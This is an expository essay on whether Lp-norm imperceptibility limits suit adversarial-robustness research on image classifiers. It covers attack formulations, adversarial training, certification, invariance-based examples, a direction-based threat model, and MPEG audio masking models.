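# Whether mathematical imperceptibility constraints capture the attacks and defenses that matter

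## What imperceptibility limits are and why robustness research uses them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, and it labeled the image "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the image's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Teachers still introduce the subject with this pair of pictures, as in the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024).

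The difference between the two pictures is called the perturbation. Researchers who test a model's robustness, or how well it withstands such attacks, have to specify how large a perturbation the attacker may use. Most set this limit as a mathematical distance instead of asking people what they can see. The distance stands in for imperceptibility. If nobody can see the change, the picture still shows a panda, and "gibbon" is plainly an error.

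Researchers use the term in different ways. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, kept the wide meaning given above and complained that much of the literature had narrowed it to small changes to inputs that the model handles correctly. The narrow meaning is still common. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes smallness in its definition. The wide meaning is safer for asking whether smallness matters because it does not assume an answer.

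### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. An 8-bit grayscale image has one whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white) for each pixel, and a color image has three per pixel. A perturbation is a list of the same length that holds the change to each number. An Lp norm measures the size of the perturbation as a single number. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one value.

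Take four pixels, and suppose an attacker changes them by +3, 0, −4 and 0. Two values changed, so the L0 norm is 2. The L2 norm is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L-infinity norm is 4. Two other perturbations of the same four pixels show how far the choice of norm matters:

| Changes to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +3, +3, +3, +3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
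| 0, 0, +9, 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The smallest change is in a different row for each norm. Papers often rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so an L-infinity norm of 4 becomes 4/255, or about 0.016.

The norm limit, written ε (epsilon), is the size of the largest change that an evaluation allows. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255. Mathematicians call the set of all inputs within the limit a ball around the original, even when it is shaped like a box, as it is with L-infinity.

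### The standard attack problem

A norm limit is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, claims about a defense are either impossible or trivial to refute. Some restriction is unavoidable because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the network's internal weights or replace the panda image with one of a gibbon.

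Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used much the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may add any perturbation up to ε, and wins if the model errs. In the strictest version, which researchers call white-box, the attacker also knows the model completely. As mathematics, the task is:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and δ (delta) is the perturbation. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. L is the loss, a score that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The double bars with the small p mean the size of δ in the chosen Lp norm. The attacker searches the ball for the point with the highest loss.

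The formula changes x but not y, on the assumption that the altered input still deserves its original label. Keeping ε small is supposed to guarantee this. Human perception enters the formula only through this assumption.

Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem approximately with a single-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, then moves each value by ε in that direction. They argued that this works so well because small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack can shift the output by ε × m × n. A 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per value, the output moves by about 3.

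Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and projects the perturbation back into the ball after each one. For L-infinity, this means clipping each value to between −ε and ε. If ε is 8 and the accumulated changes are 10, −3, 7 and −12, the projection changes them to 8, −3, 7 and −8.

### How small perturbations entered the field

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the problem as finding the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that makes a network output a chosen wrong label while all pixel values stay in the valid range, the reverse of the later standard formulation. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508. They assumed that imperceptible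 changes do not normally alter what an image shows, and concluded that the networks lacked the stability expected of them.

In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", experiments on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset show that the size of a change poorly predicts its effect on a network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations designed to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

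Goodfellow and colleagues moved to the L-infinity norm and based their argument on sensor precision rather than human vision. A sensor or file format discards differences below its own precision, so a classifier should not respond to them either. This argument fits the panda example but not the larger limits in the same paper, which were 0.25 for MNIST and 0.1 for preprocessed images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. They justified the MNIST limit differently, on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them after such a change. So as early as 2014, a norm limit could mean either that nobody can see the change or that anybody can still read the image, and these two meanings call for very different values of ε.

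The version that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrapped the attack problem inside the training problem:

minimize over θ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. This procedure, called adversarial training, generates new adversarial examples against the current model at each step and trains the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity. They treated the L-infinity ball as a natural choice and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

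"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step projected gradient attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%. This is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model.

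### Why a norm was convenient

Researchers adopted norm limits partly because they are easy to compute with. An L2 norm has a gradient almost everywhere, so Szegedy and colleagues could add the size of the perturbation to the loss and reduce both together with a standard optimizer. Projecting onto an L-infinity ball, as in the example above, takes one line of code. No similarly simple method exists for the set of images that a person would take for the original.

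A norm also let people compare results. If two groups both report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, their results can be compared directly, and a third group can try to refute either claim under the same limit. Carlini and colleagues insist that attacks stay within the limit claimed for a defense. If a defense is claimed to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack must stay within 1.5 to break it.

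Imperceptibility limits also help researchers measure accuracy, which requires correct labels. Nobody has labeled the enormous number of images that an attacker could produce. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the norm ball solves this by applying the label of a known image to everything near it. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the small-norm problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. This account is first-hand, since Goodfellow is an author of both papers.

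Finally, a norm is open to proof. An attack that fails shows only that this attack failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's output on a given input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out one widely used method, randomized smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times over and outputs the label that comes up most often. If the top label has probability at least p₁ under the noise, and the runner-up at most p₂, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

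R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer. Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. The proof depends on how Gaussian noise behaves under shifts of a known Euclidean length. Replace the length with "whatever a person would overlook" and there is nothing to calculate with.

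Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 test images, and a certificate covers 35 of the others. The model's true robustness at that limit is then between 35% and 60%. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible, even for simple norm limits.

### The customary limits

Most evaluations now use one of a few limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the limits for a public leaderboard of image classifiers at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by about 3% of its range, and 4/255 by about 1.6%.

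Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, and the CIFAR-10 value of 8 out of 255 goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues. The stated rationale is that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, and Gilmer and colleagues note that perturbations in the newer work are usually large enough to see. ε does have one firm upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image uniform gray, which no classifier could label. The choice of ε between the smallest change an image file can record and that upper limit is largely a matter of convention.

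The two CIFAR-10 limits also allow different attacks. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of an image has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. Conversely, an attack within the L2 limit could change a single value by half its range, far more than 8/255.

Fixed limits let researchers measure progress. In 2021 the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a limit of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The 2021 model was tested against stronger attacks, so the real gain is probably somewhat larger, though that model also had extra training data.

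### Four separate questions

Disputes about norm limits often run together four questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

Experiments can settle whether a norm limit matches the changes people notice in images and sound. Audio coding and vision science have their own models of what people notice, fitted to human measurements, and researchers can compare a norm limit with them. Zhao holds that the norm ball makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible but is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

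Whether attackers need to go unnoticed depends on who is attacking what, and on whether anyone is looking. A perfect formula for visibility would not help answer this question, because it would only define more exactly a restriction that some attackers may not face.

Scores within the limit may overstate a defense even when the evaluation is sound. A weak attack can inflate robust accuracy, but a model that truly withstands every change inside the ball can also fail against one outside it, such as a small rotation. Carlini and colleagues would not call that defense broken, since its makers never claimed it would resist such changes, but they accept that the failure may show the defense to be of limited use in practice.

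Carlini and colleagues think the limit is useful even if it is unrealistic, though they call norm-limited threat models "highly limited". They argue mainly that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the test is worth passing even though passing it proves little about the world. The limit also has uses that involve no attacker, such as measuring how far machine perception still differs from human perception and finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, and a deliberate search may do better. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such reasons can be good, but they deny that the original hope for this toy problem came true. By 2018 its best solutions trained directly on the problem's own metric, and they seemed not to carry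 over to other threat models.

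## What a distance limit can and cannot express: the mathematical arguments

A norm limit can wrongly forbid changes that leave a picture looking much the same, and it can wrongly allow changes that turn it into a picture of something else. Arithmetic is enough to demonstrate the first error, but demonstrating the second requires asking a few people what they see.

### Moving an edge by one pixel

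A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, might be black on the left and white on the right, with a straight vertical edge between them. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, one pixel in each of the 224 rows turns from black to white. Each pixel has three values, scaled from 0 to 1, so 672 values change by 1 and the other 149,856 stay the same.

The L-infinity norm of this change is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the customary limit of 8/255. Its L2 norm is √672, or about 26, while an attacker who changes every value in the image by the full 8/255 reaches about 12. By both measures, the shifted edge is larger than any change the limit allows. By the L0 norm it is smaller, because the shift changes less than 0.5% of the values and the attacker may change all of them.

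Raising ε does not help. An L-infinity limit of 1 would admit the shifted edge, but it would admit every other image too.

The exact figures vary for photographs, whose edges are softer and more numerous, but the cause is the same. A norm compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so it cannot distinguish moved content from changed content. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight rotations and shifts, which people barely notice. He adds that a norm weights every pixel equally, although some, such as those that form edges, matter more to what people see.

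### A different digit within the limit

The opposite error is easiest to see on the MNIST digits, where some researchers have used an L-infinity limit of 0.4. Background pixels are close to 0 and pen strokes close to 1. This limit lets an attacker dim an existing stroke to about 0.6 and draw a new one at about 0.4. The two strokes then differ in brightness by only about 0.2, and a reader may well see a different digit.

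Photographs have the same problem when the limit is an L2 norm. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) replaced the ball in an ImageNet photograph labeled "tennis ball" with a strawberry. The change had an L2 norm of 23.2. Another change to the same photograph, which they describe as imperceptible, had a norm of 24.3, so any L2 limit that allows it also allows the strawberry. Replacing an object that fills a small part of the picture changes few pixels, which keeps the L2 norm low.

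These norms are much larger than the ones in common use. On a 224 by 224 image, the ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of at most about 6. The photographs show that the L2 norm is a poor guide to meaning, but they do not show that the usual limits are wide enough to swap one object for another.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer although the true label stays the same. An invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse: the true label changes and the model's answer does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for an input x that the model f classifies correctly. Write O(x) for the true label, which in practice means the label people give. An altered input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example within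 the limit ε if

- f(x*) = f(x),
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still give x* a label,
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The last condition keeps the definition from being trivial. Without it, any "3" that the model classifies as an "8" would count as an attack on every "8" in the dataset.

Standard robust accuracy cannot detect this failure because it checks whether the model keeps the original label everywhere inside the ball. A model that calls the strawberry a tennis ball is therefore scored as correct. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable, since no perturbation can change its answer.

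Jacobsen and colleagues describe a less extreme example. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust in L-infinity, because most MNIST pixels are near 0 or 1 and a change of 0.4 rarely moves a pixel across the threshold. But an attacker can start from a "1" and raise selected background pixels to just under 0.5, so that a person reads a "4". Thresholding makes the altered image identical to the original, so any classifier that uses this step must give both the same label.

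Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a particular image a different true label. Suppose the norm does not match human labeling perfectly, so that some changes larger than ε* leave the true label the same. If the evaluation sets ε at or below ε*, it leaves out those harmless changes, and the model may still fail on them. If it sets ε above ε*, the allowed changes include one that alters the true label, and a model that is robust to every allowed change must get the resulting image wrong. Since ε* differs from image to image, a single ε for a whole dataset can be too narrow for some images and too wide for others.

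Tramèr and colleagues prove that a better distance, one that always respects labels, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if, for every image x, every image with the same label is closer to x than any image with a different label. With an aligned distance, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one labeled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images have the same label and 1 if they do not.

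The proof rules out a distance that tracks labels perfectly, but it leaves open whether a distance could predict well which changes people notice. Alignment is a very strong demand, and human judgments of similarity do not meet it either. Most people would say that a husky looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua, although the husky and the chihuahua are both dogs.

Testing for one kind of failure can also miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Their classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. It ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates but is right on nearly 100% of ordinary test points. If an attacker moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, the true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. For a point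 on the outer sphere, an attacker can shrink the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarge the ignored ones, which changes the answer while the point stays on that sphere. Conventional attacks that keep inner-sphere points on the inner sphere would find no errors.

### The digit-labeling study

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to perturbations within fairly large norm limits.

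Their automated attack uses no model. It rotates each training digit from the other classes by up to 20 degrees and shifts, slants or resizes it, then picks the result closest to the test digit. For the L0 norm, it then copies over only the groups of pixels that seem necessary to change the digit. The successful L0 attacks changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For L-infinity, the attack blends the test digit toward the other digit as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also made examples by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

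Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Share of images whose label people changed |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

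The two automated figures of 55% and 21% may be somewhat high, because the 2019 version of the study lists the same percentages but counts only 48 and 14 of 100 images as meeting the 70% rule. The result for handmade examples at 0.4 is hard to dispute, and it alone shows that a limit of 0.4 does not preserve the digit.

The researchers then gave the successful automated examples to six models and counted how often each model agreed with the new human label. All six agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The two ABS (analysis by synthesis) models compare an image with learned models of how each digit looks, and the binary version first converts each pixel to black or white.

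| Model | L0 examples | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defense designed for L0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended model did worse than the undefended one. Some of these comparisons go beyond what a defense promised, such as testing the L0 defense on L-infinity examples, and Tramèr and colleagues say that those should not count as attacks. The numbers of images are also small. The middle column fits a total of 21 images, and the undefended network disagreed with people on 14 of them, so robustness training cannot be the whole explanation. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples, about the same as ABS and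 the L-infinity model, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the baseline.

A further experiment avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the same examples. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

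A model can learn to be too robust and still score well on the ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean MNIST is. Its digits are centered, straightened and nearly black and white, so the test set contains few images that would expose the error. A model can also rely on clues that hold only in this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an "8" in MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly affects it, but people don't recognize an "8" that way. When the researchers rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often, though those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

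The customary limit for photographs in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is roughly a tenth of the smaller L-infinity limit in this study. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who labeled CIFAR-10 images, and they criticize defenses that aim for 32/255. The customary limit is about a third of the change that misled people. The argument against wide limits is therefore strong, but there is only a weak case that 8/255 already lets an attacker change what a photograph shows. The argument would apply more strongly to photographs if researchers raised their limits as defenses improved.

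### What a certificate proves

Zhang and colleagues published a certified network in 2019, with a proof that it keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated examples at that limit. It gave the original test label on 96% of them, in line with the proof, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time.

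The proof is valid. The model kept its answer, as the certificate guaranteed, so it was wrong on the 37% and 88% of images whose label people changed, which leaves the figures of 63% and 12%. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same throughout the ball. Concluding that the answer is also right at every point requires a separate assumption about ε.

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that randomized smoothing, the noise-based method described in the previous section, works with any classifier because it needs only the model's class probabilities under noise. But it estimates those probabilities from samples, so its certificates can be wrong. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing wrongly certifies an input in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs.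 *LipNeXt* uses a deterministic method, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and extends it to models with billions of parameters.

The certified regions are small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. For one earlier method in its comparison, the share of images classified correctly with a certificate falls from 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2% at a radius of 3. Turning a single color pixel from black to white is a change with an L1 norm of 3, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L1 norm of about 96.

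A certificate in one norm also guarantees little in another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that, for an image with d values, an L2 certificate of radius r guarantees safety in L-infinity only up to r/√d. The certificate in the previous section had an L2 radius of 0.64. On a 224 by 224 color image, √d is about 388, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0016 per value. That is less than half of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record, so an attacker who changes every value by one step is outside the certified region.

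### Detection without distinction

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Papers usually describe a certificate as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that the input is unaltered and the model's answer is correct. Researchers can check this on a test set, but an operator, who has only the input that arrived, usually cannot. If an attacker has already altered the input, the model computes a certificate around the altered version and may certify the wrong label. The certificate is then a lower bound on the distance back to an input the model would classify correctly.

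They call this the paradox of detection without distinction, because a certificate does not distinguish a clean input from an attacked one. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 for every input, so its output carries no information about the input. With a noise level of 0.5, the smoothing formula still gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34.

Cullen and colleagues' other objections are more practical. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they want to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Certificates for Lp norms are unlikely to cover rotations, and they do not address attacks that plant hidden behavior during training or steal the model. Many certified regions are so small that imperceptible attacks exist outside them. The researchers' greatest concern is that the word "guarantee"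 may lead an operator to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater". They argue for this prediction about human behavior but do not measure it.

Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they think the false confidence may outweigh the benefit. They also concede that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the certified norm and distance, which is a better starting point for a reply.

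Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.3, and the input that arrives has a certificate of 0.5, meaning that the model gives the same label to every input within 0.5 of it. The original input is within 0.3, so the model would have given it the same label, and the attack achieved nothing. An attack of this size can change the label only if the altered input has a certificate of 0.3 or less. An operator who rejects all such inputs stops every successful attack of this size, but also rejects some unaltered inputs. The operator still cannot tell which of the accepted inputs were altered, but knows that no alteration of this size changed their labels.

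The reasoning fails if the attacker can move the input farther than the operator assumed. An attacker who can move it by 1.0 may place it deep inside the region of the wrong label, where it receives a certificate of 0.5 like any other input. The disagreement is therefore about whether real attackers stay within the limit, and a certificate cannot show whether they do.

Within its limit, a certificate gives a cautious lower bound on robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared measured robustness with certified accuracy for a system that detects attacks on computer networks. Measured robustness was higher in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the study measured robustness only on inputs the model had classified correctly, but calculated certified accuracy on all inputs. The attacks were also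 fairly weak, because the researchers built them against a different model and then transferred them.

### Scoring a change by its direction

The direction of a change might be a better measure of how much it matters than its length. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a threat model called Projected Displacement that uses both. They call a change unsafe if it alters the true label and safe if it doesn't. A direction is unsafe if a large enough step in that direction changes the true label.

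To find such directions, the method stores 50 training images from each class. For an input x with a known label, each stored image z from another class defines an unsafe direction u, which points from x to z and has length 1. The score of a perturbation δ is

the largest value, over all stored z, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ × ‖z − x‖₂)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far δ goes in the direction u. Dividing by half the distance to z gives a score of exactly 1 to a change that moves x halfway to a stored image of another class.

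In a two-pixel example, x is at (0, 0), and the only stored images of other classes are at (10, 0) and (0, 20). The change (4, 0) moves 4 units toward the nearer image. Half the distance to that image is 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The change (0, 4) moves 4 units toward the farther image and scores 4/10 = 0.4. The change (−4, 0) moves toward neither image, so it scores 0. All three changes have an L2 norm of 4. A change's score also depends on the starting image, which determines the directions and distances to the stored images.

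The allowed set is convex and has flat sides, so an attack can work with it almost as easily as with a norm ball. Scaling a perturbation scales its score by the same factor, so an attacker can bring any perturbation within the limit by shrinking it.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the conference version of the paper, illustrates the method with a photograph of rose hips and four changes that all have an L-infinity norm of 240/255. A change in color saturation scores 0.38, random noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, while a change that turns the picture into one of another class scores 3.16. The order is sensible, although the blur exceeds 1, the researchers' threshold for a low score.

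In a larger test, they applied 30 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated all of this damage as safe and counted the difference between two photographs of different classes as unsafe. Many kinds of safe damage had L-infinity norms as large as those of the unsafe changes, so no L-infinity limit could separate the two. Projected Displacement separated most of them. It did about as well as DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained on human judgments of similarity, but needed no such judgments.

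The scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with strong damage, give an idea of what the method gets right and wrong:

| Change | L-infinity | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Different class | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Occlusion: checkerboard cutout | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Occlusion: spatter | 0.81 | 0.63 |
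| Occlusion: inverse sparkles | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 |

Blur, compression and most of the occlusions score low, as they should. Snow, fog and added brightness score high. Muthukumar and colleagues defend high scores for severe weather and digital effects by arguing that these remove most of the useful information from a picture. That argument is less convincing for brightness, which more likely scores high because brightening every pixel moves a picture toward every bright picture in the stored set, whatever it shows. Random noise has no such common direction, which helps explain its low score.

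The method requires a fixed list of classes, labeled examples of each, and the correct label of the image under attack. For ImageNet, the stored images come to about 7.5 billion numbers. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb. In theory, an exact version would use the true boundary between classes. A perfect classifier would be robust under it up to a score of 1, so robustness and correctness would no longer conflict. But anyone who knew that boundary would already have solved the classification problem, which is the obstacle Tramèr and colleagues identified for distances in general.

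Projected Displacement does not measure visibility either. Muthukumar and colleagues say that it cannot rank two safe changes by how noticeable they are, and that it is not designed to recognize inputs unlike any real photograph. A change that does not lead toward any of the stored images scores close to 0, however large it is.

When the researchers evaluated existing defenses, they kept an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and added a limit on the new score. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and XCiT-L12's rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it from last place to above another model. Some increase was inevitable because the attacker had fewer options. The attacks were also ordinary L-infinity attacks that the researchers reduced afterward to meet the new limit, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for that limit would often give lower, more accurate figures.

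## How audio coding and vision science predict what people notice

Engineers who compress music also need to know which changes people will miss. A codec, the program that compresses and restores a recording, saves space by storing numbers less precisely. The rounding errors perturb the original, but they do no harm if nobody hears them. Audio engineers and vision scientists have used measurements of human perception to build models that predict how large an error can be before someone notices it.

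### From a sound wave to a threshold in quiet

The 1992 MPEG-1 audio standard has three versions, called layers. Layer III is MP3. The standard includes two example models of human hearing. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) goes through the simpler one, model 1, step by step. The standard recommends model 2 for MP3, but both models use the same principles.

Model 1 cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 512 samples, which last about 12 milliseconds at CD quality. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of the sound at each frequency, in steps of about 86 Hz. The model expresses strength as sound pressure level in decibels (dB), where each additional 10 dB means ten times the energy. The faintest sounds people can detect are near 0 dB, and sound at 140 dB is painful.

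Even in silence, people hear some frequencies better than others. The threshold in quiet is the level at which a listener just detects a pure tone when there is no other sound. With the frequency f in kilohertz, a common approximation is

T_quiet(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

This gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, −3.4 dB at 4 kHz and 66 dB at 16 kHz. A 20 dB tone is therefore easy to hear at 4 kHz but inaudible at 100 Hz and 16 kHz, although its energy is the same at all three frequencies. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified hearing model to hide perturbations in speech, and its appendix contains this formula and the other hearing formulas below.

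The next step converts frequencies to the Bark scale, which follows the way the inner ear separates them. Each place along a membrane in the inner ear responds most strongly to one frequency and less strongly to its neighbors, so the ear works like a row of overlapping filters. The width of such a filter is called a critical band. It is about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz and about 20% of the center frequency above that. One Bark is the width of one critical band:

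b(f) = 13 arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7.5)²)

On the Bark scale, 1 kHz is at 8.5 and 4 kHz is at 17.3. An increase of 100 Hz is 0.62 Bark from 1 kHz but only 0.14 Bark from 4 kHz.

### How one sound hides another

Masking occurs when a loud sound, the masker, makes a quieter one inaudible. Model 1 searches each frame for two kinds of masker, tones and noise. It counts a peak in the spectrum as a tone if the peak is at least 7 dB stronger than nearby frequencies. It then adds up the remaining energy in each critical band and treats the sum as a single noise masker. Finally, it discards any masker below the threshold in quiet and keeps only the stronger of any two maskers within half a Bark of each other.

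The model separates tones from noises because noise hides other sounds much better than tones do. In experiments that Painter and Spanias describe, noise at 80 dB hid a tone at 76 dB in the same critical band, but a tone at 80 dB hid noise only up to 56 dB.

A masker also affects neighboring critical bands, although the effect weakens with distance. For a tone of level L at Bark position b, the threshold at a distance of d Bark is

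T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 b − s × d

The slope s is 27 dB per Bark toward lower frequencies. Toward higher frequencies, it is 27 − 0.37 × (L − 40) dB per Bark for tones with a level L above 40 dB, so the threshold falls more slowly on that side, especially for loud tones.

The last step combines the thresholds of all the maskers with the threshold in quiet. The model converts the decibels back into energies, adds them and converts the total into decibels again:

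θ(f) = 10 log₁₀( 10^(T_quiet(f)/10) + the sum over all maskers of 10^(T/10) )

Two 40 dB thresholds at the same frequency combine to 43 dB. These totals form the global masking threshold, θ, below which an added sound should be inaudible at each frequency.

Pan (1995) explains in *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression* that Model 2 predicts each frequency component from the two preceding frames. Instead of sorting sounds into tones and noises, the model treats a component as more tonal the more predictable it is.

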